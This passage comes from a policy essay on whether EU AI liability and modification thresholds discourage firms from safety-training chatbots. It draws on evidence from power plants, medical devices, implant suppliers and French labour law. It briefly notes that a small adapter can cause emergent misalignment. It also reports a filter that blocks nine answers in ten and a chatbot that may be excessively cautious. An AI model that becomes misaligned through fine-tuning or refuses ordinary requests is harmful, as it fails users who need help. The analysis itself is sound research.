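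In all these experiments the training data contained bad advice or unsafe code, while the wellbeing firm would train on good replies. But poor advice could slip in unnoticed if, for example, clinicians wrote 5,000 conversations and an AI model drafted the other 45,000. The experiments do not show how much poor advice the data can contain without harming the model. The firm would also have to test its chatbot on topics beyond suicide, because faults might appear in its answers about medicines or money.

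### Using training and filters together

Wu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, because they ran the same model with and without training and with and without a filter. Their filter applies fixed rules, tries to repair answers that break them, and replaces those it cannot repair with advice to consult a clinician. They tested on 1,000 difficult medical conversations written by physicians. Training helped on this test, unlike on the earlier ones.

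| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that broke the rules, with no filter | Rule-breaking answers that reached users, with the filter | Answers the filter let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87% | 0% | 9.8% |
| After training | 42% | 0% | 64.3% |

With safety training, the filter blocked far fewer answers. Without training, it still achieved a perfect safety score, which makes training look unnecessary on safety alone, but it did so by blocking nine answers in ten. Someone who asks a wellbeing chatbot for help and almost always gets advice to see a professional will probably stop using it.

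The filter let through some potentially harmful answers. An emergency physician reviewed 50 cases from another part of the study, which used a larger Llama model. Of the 30 answers that had passed the filter, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, including two as catastrophic. All five contained errors of clinical reasoning that the rules did not cover, such as a misread laboratory result. The 20 messages that the filter had blocked or referred were harmless, but all of them lacked critical information. One reviewer and 50 cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show why counting broken rules can make a filter look better than it is.

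Data from real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, suggest that a trained model can catch what a filter misses. The company trained its model on psychotherapy data and expert examples, and runs a separate filter alongside it. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. An AI judge marked 800 as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the filter had already caught 456 of those. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80.

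One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. The filter did not react when the user later wrote only in the code, but the chatbot understood and offered help.

This result is encouraging for training, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. Stamatis and colleagues did not test an ordinary model with a good crisis prompt on the same conversations. Such a model might also have kept track of the code, as might a filter that scanned the whole conversation, like the one Areias and colleagues tested. Ash was also trained far more extensively than a small firm's adapter would be.

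In a separate test of 30 questions about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models, which again had no system prompt. But Ash directly answered only about 5% of the suicide questions that clinicians considered least risky, while three versions of GPT-5 directly answered all of them. Ash's indirectness could be tact or excessive caution, and the study did not ask clinicians which. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI.

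### When discouraging training does harm

No published experiment seems to have compared crisis training with a good prompt and filter on the same wellbeing chatbot. The nearest results suggest that a carefully built wrapper can provide much of the benefit, but that a system prompt alone probably cannot. The fourth step of the deterrence argument, that the substitute is less safe, therefore depends on what a firm does instead of training. It is strongest for a firm that only adds two sentences about helplines to its system prompt.

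A firm that builds a serious wrapper may do much of the same work as one that fine-tunes the model. Sword Health's filters are trained models, and the wellbeing firm could train one on its clinicians' conversations. A threshold that counts only changes to the base model would then lead the firm to do its safety training in a separate model, even if a regulator later decided that replacing a filter can also modify a system. The firm would lose some of the subtlety that training gives the chatbot's own replies, but it would keep the base model's safeguards and could test or replace the filter separately.

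Whether it matters that a firm gives up training also depends on how likely the training was to work. Suppose, with new invented figures, that the wellbeing firm's prompt and filter leave a 5% chance of a death that would cost €5 million. Crisis training costs €50,000. If it succeeds, it cuts the chance to 2% and prevents €150,000 of expected harm. If it fails, it raises the chance to 7% and adds €100,000. With q as the chance of success, the training is worthwhile for society only if

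150,000q − 100,000(1 − q) > 50,000

which means that q must be above 60%. A law that discourages firms with less chance of success than that is doing some good, whatever their intentions.

If the firm can reliably test whether its training has worked, and returns to the original model when it hasn't, a failure costs only the €50,000 already spent. Ignoring the cost of testing, the training is worthwhile if q is above one third. For firms whose chance of success is between one third and 60%, a rule that led them to train and test would be better than one that led them to leave the model alone. It would also be better than no rule if they would otherwise release the model untested.

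## What happened in other industries when modification brought new duties

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI firms skip safety training to avoid a legal threshold, but economists have studied similar rules elsewhere. Williams and colleagues look to aviation, pharmaceuticals and chemicals for ideas on how to regulate modifiers. Studies of American power plants, medical implants and French employers offer better evidence on how firms respond. Medical devices also provide an example of a regulator that approves changes in advance.

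### Upgrading an old power plant

When Congress tightened American air pollution law in the 1970s, it applied the strictest standards only to new plants, because refitting old ones is expensive and sparing their owners gave them less reason to fight the law. Legislators expected new plants to replace the old ones over time. To stop owners from rebuilding old plants piece by piece instead, Congress created New Source Review in 1977. The programme requires owners of large existing plants to get a permit before making a major modification, and the plant has to meet modern standards for the permit to be granted.

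The Clean Air Act defines a modification as a physical or operational change that increases the amount of any pollutant a plant emits, or adds a new one. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *State of New York, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005) that the definition requires both a change and a resulting increase. Routine maintenance does not count. A modified plant must use the best available control technology if its area meets the national air standards. If the area fails them, the plant must reach the lowest achievable emission rate and arrange for cuts elsewhere that offset its own increase.

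For a coal plant, the largest cost is usually a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) says a scrubber can cost 30% as much as the plant. For a $500 million plant, even a 5% chance of having to install one would add $7.5 million to the expected cost of an upgrade.

Owners also had trouble telling which upgrades counted as major modifications. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would burn less fuel and break down less often. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that this was a major modification. The company eventually avoided the new standards by agreeing to limit the plant's output to its earlier level, but it gave up part of the upgrade's benefit.

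In November 1999 the government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. It wanted the plants to install modern controls or shut down, and sought fines of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies said they had regarded such work as routine. The National Coal Council, an industry body, called the programme "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units".

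### Whether owners held back

Two studies tested that complaint. List, McHone and Millimet (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and 2,200 about closing them in New York State from 1980 to 1990. For most industries, the review costs more in areas that fail the air standards, so if it deters modifications, plants there should make fewer of them. They did. The rule also did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants.

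Areas with dirty air differ from cleaner ones in other ways, such as the age of their industries, and the comparison may partly reflect those differences. Because a modification can make a plant cleaner, dirtier or simply bigger, a fall in total modifications shows that owners avoided changes, but not that the public lost improvements.

Bushnell and Wolfram looked for that loss directly. Their 2006 draft used data on nearly 900 coal-fired generating units at more than 300 plants. Some plants already had scrubbers and so had little to fear from a review. The others were at risk. The draft compared the two groups before, during and after 1998 to 2002, when enforcement was at its height. In simplified form, the equation was

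ln(I) = β₁·ln(Q) + β₂·(N × E) + β₃·(N × A) + plant and year effects

- I is what the plant spent on an input, such as capital equipment.
- Q is how much electricity it produced.
- N is 1 for a plant without a scrubber and 0 for a plant with one.
- E is 1 during the enforcement period and 0 otherwise.
- A is 1 in 2003 and 2004, after enforcement had eased.

The key number, β₂, measures how much spending at the plants at risk changed during the enforcement period, compared with spending at the plants that had scrubbers. If owners were putting off upgrades, β₂ should be negative for spending on capital equipment.

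In the version of the test that best supports the industry's complaint, capital spending was 6.1% lower at the plants at risk. That version excluded plants already covered by a separate acid rain programme and corrected for the possibility that large projects themselves reduce output. In simpler versions, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Bushnell and Wolfram found no clear fall in spending on operations and maintenance, and could rule out a fuel efficiency loss as small as 1%. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), the final version of their paper, likewise concludes that enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions.

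One weakness of the comparison is that plants with scrubbers were younger and much larger, and spending in the two groups had followed different trends before 1998. Most of the checks in the 2006 draft are meant to correct for these differences, which is one reason the size of the effect depends on the version.

For the argument about AI, these results support the claim that firms respond to a threshold by changing their products less, but not the claim that the public ends up worse off. The 2006 draft suggests two explanations. The industry may have exaggerated, or owners may have made up the missing investment once the rules relaxed. Some evidence points to such a recovery after 2002, but it is weaker than the evidence for the original fall in investment. A chatbot company might not be able to catch up in the same way, because an improvement two years later doesn't help a user whom the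 chatbot fails this year.

The lawsuits also seem to have done some good. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) studied how electricity companies reacted to the threat of being sued. A plant was more likely to be named in a suit if it had a history of high emissions and large investments. The paper found that emissions fell at these plants just before the suits. The owners may have burned cleaner coal or run the plants less, neither of which requires a major modification.

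The same threat could therefore lead an owner to both pollute less and invest less. A chatbot company that feared both lawsuits from bereaved families and action by regulators might similarly add filters and prompts without modifying the model itself.

### Keeping old equipment in service

Exempting old plants from new requirements can also keep them running longer. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) study the biases that arise because New Source Review imposes costly sulphur dioxide controls on new boilers but not on existing ones. In *Differential Environmental Regulation*, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied power companies between 1969 and 1983. According to Bushnell and Wolfram, the 1993 study found that the difference in treatment raised the age of equipment, but that the extra age did not significantly affect total emissions.

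Bushnell and Wolfram found that generating units in areas that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere, although their exemption should have been worth more there. Local officials may have pressed for closures, or owners may have sold the right to pollute to a new business. The exemption seemed to delay retirement only where much of the rest of the state was also under strict rules, which would have made a replacement plant expensive wherever the company built it.

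The AI Act's grace period for older high-risk systems creates a similar incentive. It is probably weaker than in the power industry, because a boiler can run for decades, while customers soon notice when a competitor uses a newer model.

### The exemption for pollution controls

A plant can trigger New Source Review by installing equipment meant to reduce its pollution. For instance, burners that produce less nitrogen oxide can produce more carbon monoxide. Because an increase in any pollutant counts under the Clean Air Act, a large enough rise in carbon monoxide makes installing the burners a modification, no matter how much they reduce nitrogen oxide.

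The EPA tried to solve this by exempting pollution control projects from review, first at electric utilities in a 1992 rule and then in other industries in a 2002 rule. A project that reduced one pollutant but increased another would be exempt if its net effect was "environmentally beneficial". The agency said it wanted to remove a "regulatory disincentive" that might stop companies from controlling pollution. The complaint about AI liability thresholds is almost the same.

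In June 2005 the D.C. Circuit struck down the exemption. The EPA admitted that these projects were literally changes, but argued that Congress had not meant to cover them and that discouraging them would be absurd. The court disagreed that it would be absurd, because Congress could reasonably have decided that trade-offs between pollutants are hard to measure and that any significant increase in a pollutant should get a review. In 1970 Congress had considered and rejected a definition that left out "pollution abatement facilities". When it wanted an exemption, as for certain clean coal technology in 1990, it wrote one into the statute.

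The ruling did not affect the simplest improvements, which cut one pollutant without raising any other. These projects never needed the exemption, because a change counts as a modification only if it increases emissions of some pollutant. The court rejected an agency rule that let a cut in one pollutant offset an increase in another.

Training a chatbot to handle crises could involve a similar trade-off if it missed fewer suicidal users but sent more people who are merely tired to a crisis line.

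The case also suggests some caution about official guidance. Even if the European Commission interprets "substantial modification" to cover only changes for the worse, the Court of Justice could rule, as the American court did, that an agency cannot add an exception the legislature left out. The Commission would have a stronger argument than the EPA did, because the AI Act's preamble refers to ordinary product law.

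The 2002 rule also excused companies from keeping records if they saw no reasonable possibility that a change would count as a modification. The court sent this provision back to the agency because, without records, enforcement officials could not check whether a company's judgement had been reasonable. Officials would face the same problem with a firm that modifies an AI model, decides privately that its training was insubstantial, and keeps no test results.

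The court upheld the other part, which let a plant change its equipment freely if it accepted a ten-year limit on its total emissions of a pollutant and stayed below it. In six pilot projects, the companies had cut emissions to between 27% and 83% below their limits, partly to leave room for later growth, and none had exceeded them. Environmental groups objected that the pilots used shorter permits than the final rule and based the limits on more recent emissions. The EPA forecast a smaller 10% to 33% for the full programme. Six volunteers are a small and probably favourable sample, but the arrangement avoids the disincentive because the owner no longer has to work out whether each improvement counts as a modification.

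### Where New Source Review stands now

The EPA also tried a numerical threshold. An August 2003 rule treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. Bushnell and Wolfram thought this effectively ended the risk of a forced refit. ELR's *New York v. EPA* (2006) records that the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in March of that year.

The most recent change favored industry. On 28 July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA air permitting policy from President Trump's first term that companies had long wanted (Guillén, 2026, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*). They had argued that the older rules made many upgrades too expensive. Environmental groups called the change a loophole for large polluters, and the court left room for them to challenge individual cases. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation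 Process* describes the dispute as being over how to determine whether a modification triggers a new review.

This appears to be the 2020 rule on project emissions accounting, under which a company counts both the decreases and increases from a single project when it first works out whether emissions will rise significantly. A decrease in one pollutant can offset only an increase in the same pollutant, so the new burners would still need a review if they released much more carbon monoxide.

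### Changing a medical device

Most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for a major change in the device's purpose or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this test to improvements too, according to its 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*. A maker that changes a device to make it significantly safer, perhaps after reports of injuries, will probably need a new clearance. The fee was about $24,000 in 2025, or a quarter of that for a small company, and preparing the evidence usually costs much more. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's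 answers.

For a device that learns from data, a maker could face this process every few months. Congress therefore gave the FDA power in December 2022 to approve future changes in advance, through what the law calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices followed in December 2024. Take a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans:

1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make. It might plan to retrain the program on scans from more hospitals so that it misses fewer small strokes.
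2. It writes a protocol for each change, which says where the new scans will come from, how it will retrain and test the program, and how it will release the update. The protocol also sets a standard for passing. The new version might have to catch at least 92% of strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.
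4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and authorises both.
5. The maker retrains the program and tests it as the protocol requires. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application, but must document the change and tell users what is different.
6. If the new version fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change that the plan does not describe goes through the ordinary process.

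The plan keeps the duty to test and removes the delay. It also makes release depend on the test results, so a version that catches more strokes but raises too many false alarms does not reach patients.

There is little evidence that makers were holding back improvements before these plans existed. In a 2019 discussion paper on modifications to AI-based software, the FDA noted that the devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which do not change as they are used. Makers could have been avoiding new reviews, but hospitals could also have preferred programs that behave the same way every day, and most makers of AI devices had been selling them for only a short time.

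Experience with other devices suggests that review does not stop improvement. In *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2014), Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim found that between 1979 and 2012 the FDA approved 77 original applications for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar heart devices, and 5,829 supplements to them, a median of 50 for each original. Makers applied for these changes even though the devices go through a stricter process than 510(k) clearance. Many of the changes were minor, though, and the records leave out any changes that makers decided were not worth an application. The makers were also large companies selling expensive products, so a fee and a few months' delay mattered less to them than they would to a small chatbot firm.

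### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, a polymer made by DuPont. The implants broke apart in some patients and damaged the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants threatened other suppliers around the same time. In the early 1990s several large producers, including DuPont and Dow Corning, restricted or stopped sales of their materials for permanent implants.

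In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared the number of American patents on implants with the number on other medical devices, before and after the suits. The comparison assumes that the two would otherwise have followed similar paths. After 1990, implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not change significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

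Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A company that only supplies materials or parts for an implant can now get a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit early. It loses this protection if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the specifications in its contract.

The case illustrates the risk that base-model developers will withdraw, though it involved no threshold because the suppliers had not modified anything. A developer may earn very little from wellbeing chatbots and face large legal bills if one of them fails. Like DuPont, it could decide that these customers are not worth having, however carefully the wellbeing firm trains its model. The firm has some protection because it has already downloaded an open model, which the developer cannot take back. But it would lose access to later models if the developer closed them or barred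 their use in mental health.

The study shows that liability for one company can reduce innovation at another, which matters for AI because many products rely on a few suppliers. It does not show whether patients were better or worse off, because patents are an imperfect measure of safety. Some of the implants that nobody invented might have relieved great pain, and others might have failed as Vitek's did.

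### Staying at 49 employees

The clearest evidence of firms staying just below a legal threshold comes from French labour law. During the period economists have studied, only firms with at least 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs.

In their 2016 paper, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had far too many firms just below 50 workers, the size at which the duties begin, and too few above it. The size of this bulge shows how much firms would pay to avoid the duties, which the researchers estimate cost a firm as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. If each of 50 workers costs €40,000 a year, an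 invented figure, that comes to €46,000 a year, close to the wellbeing firm's one-time cost of €50,000 for crisis training.

They estimate that the economy loses 3.4% of national income if wages do not fall easily, as in France, and 0.9% if wages adjust freely.

Staying small also affects what firms invent. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms producing patents dropped sharply just below the threshold. When demand for their products grew, these firms also increased their patenting less than others did. The loss was in incremental inventions rather than radical ones, because a small improvement that brings a little growth is not worth the new duties, while a breakthrough might be. Safety fine-tuning is a highly incremental improvement.

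Some of the bulge at 49 employees came from misreporting. In a 2022 policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues concluded that many do. The bulge was strong in the figures that firms declared and much weaker in records based on individual employees. A firm that misstates its size avoids the duties without giving up any workers. An AI modifier could likewise understate its training compute, and the Commission would have trouble checking the figure without access to the firm's records.

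### Which of these features AI rules share

The results differ partly because of how large the new duty was, how clearly firms could tell where the threshold was, and whether improvements counted toward it.

| Rule | Size of the new duty | Visibility of the line | Do improvements count toward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US New Source Review | Very large; a scrubber can cost 30% as much as the plant | Poor | Yes, if any pollutant increases |
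| US medical device clearance | Moderate; a new application and some delay | Fair, with detailed guidance | Yes, unless an approved plan covers them |
| Liability of implant suppliers | Very large compared with the revenue | No line; any sale carried risk | Not a test of change |
| French rules at 50 employees | Moderate; like a 2.3% tax on labour | Very clear | Only if they make the firm grow |
| EU AI Act, one-third test | Small for most models, larger with systemic risk | Clear for most firms | Yes, but safety training uses little compute |
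| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Large if a customer becomes the provider | Poor until guidance appears | Yes, on the wording |

Like the French rule, the one-third test sets a clear threshold, but few firms are near it. A French firm with 49 workers reaches its threshold by hiring one more person, while the wellbeing firm would need about 33,000 times as much training to reach its own. The French evidence is therefore a poor guide to what such a firm will do, but a better guide to companies that continuously run large reinforcement learning programmes.

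The high-risk rules look more like New Source Review. If the chain of clinics retrains a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, it may take on a provider's duties even if the retraining improves the chatbot, and it cannot tell in advance whether it will. American plant owners made fewer modifications under those conditions. The evidence from coal plants suggests that the clinics might put off some retraining, but the 6.1% fall in capital spending cannot be used to predict how much. Most of a power plant's capital spending carries no risk of a review, while nearly every retraining of a high-risk chatbot could bring a provider's duties.

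The clinics could also avoid a new assessment more easily than a plant owner could avoid a review. Retraining can trigger a new conformity assessment, but the clinics could ask the original provider to do the training under its own assessment and send them the new version. Detroit Edison could not avoid a review by having someone else replace its turbine blades.

Civil liability fits none of these patterns well. The wellbeing firm is already responsible for its chatbot, so it is like the owner of a new power plant, who can install better equipment without losing an exemption. The clinics are more like the owner of an old plant, because improving the chatbot could subject them to heavier duties than they start with.

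## Rules that would spare or reward safety improvements

A rule that treats every large change alike can impose new duties on the chain of clinics for making its chatbot safer. Lawmakers can avoid this in several ways, but most depend on someone being able to tell a safety improvement from other changes, which is harder with a language model than with an ordinary software patch.

### How EU law treats security updates

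The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act, but the explanation in its preamble favours improvements. Recital 38 describes a substantial modification as an unforeseen change after which the product may no longer meet the security requirements. Under recital 39, a software update is substantial if it changes the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

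Under the same recital, an update "designed to decrease the level of cybersecurity risk" is not a substantial modification if the product's purpose stays the same, even if the update changes how the product functions or performs. A new feature released together with a security fix still has to pass the test by itself.

The European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an update is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its risk profile or affects its compliance. A security fix with bad side effects could therefore count as substantial. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the earlier draft, gives the example of replacing encryption in a way that affects compliance, which a company might well do to make the encryption stronger. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which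 had raised concerns with the Commission in April, welcomed the final version in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* because it makes routine security fixes less likely to bring disproportionate burdens.

The Act covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help with crisis training, but the Commission could take the same approach in its guidelines on high-risk AI. The clinics would then not become the depression chatbot's provider if they retrained it on cases it had missed. If they also added a voice mode that detected despair, they would need to assess the voice mode separately.

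The comparison with security updates is imperfect because an engineer can often read a patch and see what it does, but nobody can read an adapter that way. If the clinics trained one adapter on both crisis conversations and appointment booking, they could not separate the safety fix from the new feature. They could train two adapters, but the chatbot might behave differently with both running than with either alone.

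The intent to make a model safer is also weak evidence that it became safer. The medical model that Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran trained on safety examples at first broke more safety rules than it had before the training. An AI version of recital 39 of the Cyber Resilience Act should therefore require test results as well as a protective purpose. It would also need a firmer legal basis than guidelines, because the passage on security updates is in that act, not the AI Act.

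### Rules about altered safeguards

Williams and colleagues propose a test based on what the modifier did and what it knew. It would apply only if the base model was already under regulation. A modifier would then have duties if it

- intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or
- had other reason to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk.

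Regulators could list warning signs for the second case, such as an explicit warning from the base-model developer, a large gain in ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high compute threshold, perhaps 10% of the one that brings a base model under regulation. If the base-model threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifiers would be 10^24 FLOP, about 16,000 times what the wellbeing firm's crisis training uses.

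A modifier covered by the rule would have to register with the authority and describe the base model, the changes and the intended use. It would also have to show that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting where the model runs.

The wellbeing firm's base model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a regime that started at 10^25 FLOP would not cover the firm. If the firm used a larger model, its crisis training could fall under the first test on a literal reading of "altered", even though Williams and colleagues mean the removal of protections.

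They list safety fine-tuning among the safeguards a regulator might require from a modifier that has altered the original safeguards. They acknowledge that a test based only on whether safety features have changed might be too strict, because it ignores how much they changed. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing "weakened, circumvented or disabled" instead of "altered".

Even that wording would be hard to apply in some cases. Suppose the base model responds to any mention of suicide by giving a crisis line's number and declining to continue. The clinicians want it to ask plainly about suicide and keep talking about it, so their training removes a refusal. An inspector who only counted refusals would conclude that the firm had weakened the model's safeguards. The inspector would have to look at what happens to users to see that the training helped.

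A rule based on knowledge can also reward firms for not testing. A firm that never tests its chatbot may have no reason to believe that training on relaxation exercises made it less safe, while a careful firm that finds the fault takes on new duties. The regulators' warning signs would help, since they do not depend on the modifier's own tests. A legislature could also extend the rule to risks that reasonable testing would have revealed, but then every modifier would have to do some testing.

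### Changes agreed in advance

A modifier could instead get its changes approved before it trains. The first conformity assessment of a high-risk system can already cover planned retraining, much as the American plans for medical devices do. Williams and colleagues describe something similar for base models. The developer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would leave a margin for changes that customers are likely to make, and tell them where it ends. A modifier that stayed within the margin could rely on the developer's safety case instead of writing a new one.

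For example, the developer of the wellbeing firm's model could fine-tune it on several kinds of counselling data and check that the safeguards survive. It could then permit customers to train adapters on up to 200 million tokens, as long as the result passes the same safeguard tests. The firm's crisis training uses 150 million tokens, so the firm would train its adapter, run the tests and keep the results.

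However, developers cannot predict every useful change, and they may not be interested in a small firm's unusual request. A limit on tokens also offers little assurance of safety, because a single tiny adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Regulators would have to rely mainly on the safeguard tests.

Aviation has a procedure for changes that the original maker did not plan. A company that wants to modify someone else's certified aircraft, for instance by fitting winglets, applies for a supplemental type certificate. It has to test both the new part and how the change affects the whole aircraft. The clinics could use a similar procedure for crisis training outside the developer's margin, although they would have to wait for approval.

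An approved change can still cause problems in another part of a product. In Schnurr's example of the hospital system that estimates surgical risk, another company's ward alarm uses the system's scores to set its sensitivity. Because the alarm relies on the old pattern of scores, the planned update to the system may make the alarm work less well. The wellbeing firm could have the same problem if its trained chatbot asked a user directly about suicide and an old filter blocked the question. The firm would need to test the chatbot and filter together.

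Small approved changes can also add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office could consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but notes that these reviews would raise compliance costs.

### Protection from lawsuits

Those three designs would reduce providers' duties but not change civil liability. A safe harbour would protect a firm from some claims if it documented its safety training and passed suitable tests, much as Section 230(c) protects online services that moderate in good faith.

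Existing law may already weakly reward safety improvements, since following good practice can help a firm show reasonable care. Hacker and Holweg think that in a product liability case it can also suggest that no better reasonable design was available. Williams and colleagues add that courts might look to voluntary government guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care. But a firm would still have to defend the lawsuit, and it may have no suitable standard to follow. Hacker and Holweg describe the European technical standards for AI as late, often too vague and shaped disproportionately by large technology firms.

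Complete immunity would give the firm a strong reason to train. In the original example, training would save the firm the full €250,000 it expects to pay in damages, instead of €150,000. The firm would then train if it thought the chance of facing €400,000 in provider duties was below 50%, compared with 25% under the ordinary rules.

But immunity would give the firm no financial reason to improve safety further. Suppose a €20,000 filter could cut the remaining chance of a death from 4% to 2%. Under the ordinary rules, the firm would save €50,000 in expected damages, so it would buy the filter. With immunity, it would save nothing and would not buy the filter, and a bereaved family could not recover anything from the firm.

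A narrower safe harbour would prevent safety training from increasing the firm's liability for failures that the base model already had. If the chatbot misses the user who is giving away the dog both before and after training, the base-model developer could not use the firm's attempt to fix the problem to shift its own share of the blame to the firm. In the example where the firm's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this rule would keep it at 0.5 and restore the firm's gain from training to €150,000, up from €70,000. The firm would remain fully responsible for failures that its training created and would still have a reason to buy the filter.

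A firm could try to earn this protection with a little training and an easy test. The law could make that harder by requiring outsiders to write the test, but it would also need to set a passing mark high enough to rule out token efforts and low enough to include the small firms that most need reassurance.

### Duties that match the change

A threshold deters training less if crossing it costs less. The firm in the original example would still train if the duties cost it less than €100,000, or less than €20,000 if training raises its share of the damages to 0.9. Below those limits, it would train even if it were certain to become a provider. Lawmakers would then not need to separate safety training from other changes, and the firm would not need to know exactly where the threshold was.

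The AI Act's preamble already limits a model modifier's duties to the modification. The guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is more specific. Orrick explains that a company does not have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects of a product that its change did not affect. If the change does not affect the security of the product as a whole, the company's duties cover only the modified parts. Williams and colleagues would let modifiers add to the base-model developer's documents instead of starting again. They also point to EU medicines rules, under which companies only have to notify regulators of some minor changes but need approval before making major ones.

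Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small firms that customise existing models. These firms would do a short review of who might be harmed, follow a code of conduct and fill in document templates. Their civil liability would stay the same, because people harmed by a small firm's product are no less injured than those harmed by a large firm's.

The objection to lighter duties for small firms is that a company with five employees can run a chatbot for a million lonely people. Williams and colleagues consider a modifier's size a poor guide to risk. A sensible compromise would base paperwork on the size of the firm and testing on the harm its product could do. The wellbeing firm might have only a short form to complete but still have to test thoroughly how its chatbot responds to users in crisis.

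The modified part of a model is also harder to define than the modified part of an aircraft. An adapter can affect every reply, so an authority could reasonably ask the firm to test everything, which would raise the cost again. Official guidance could limit that cost by specifying what to test after a given kind of training.

### Leaving the duty with the base-model developer

Lawmakers could also exempt modifiers and require base-model developers to deal with the risks of modification. The wellbeing firm would then have no model provider's duties to avoid, so the threshold could not discourage it. Williams and colleagues expect some regulation of this kind to be necessary. Developers might have to test how easily customers could make a model dangerous, vet customers who want to fine-tune it, monitor their training and withdraw access from those who remove safeguards. A regulator might also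 require developers to block or check any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the compute used to train the original model.

Developers might forbid fine-tuning because a small customer is not worth the legal risk, much as some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Williams and colleagues also warn about surveillance, since a developer might store chat logs for long periods to prove it was monitoring its customers. People tell a wellbeing chatbot things they have told nobody else, and some would stop using it if they knew another company kept the logs.

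The AI Act already gives the provider of an AI system one reason to restrict how the system is used, because a provider that forbids high-risk uses does not have to help a company that takes over as provider. Schnurr notes that it may still have to give some help, because a separate rule requires companies that supply parts of high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give, and that rule has no such exception.

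Developers would have less reason to ban modifications if lawmakers held them responsible only for faults in the base model and for inadequate instructions. But then no one would have provider duties for a danger that came entirely from a modification, although injured people could still sue the modifier. A developer could also evade the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do training that the parent is forbidden to do.

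Developers cannot monitor open models or take them back, so rules for developers work better for closed models. But closed models are also the ones on which developers can most easily enforce a ban.

### Proving that the training worked

Any exemption for safety improvements must specify who has to prove the improvement. If the authority had to prove that a change made a chatbot more dangerous, a careless firm would benefit from keeping no records. But a firm that has to prove its change was safe must pay for the tests. Hacker and Holweg put the burden of proof on firms that use reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that statistical testing can be onerous for a company that did not build the model.

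Under the proposal, the base-model developer would test its model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. The proposed comparison also requires a copy of the original model. The wellbeing firm has one because its model is open, but a firm that fine-tunes a closed model may lose access to the original if the developer withdraws it.

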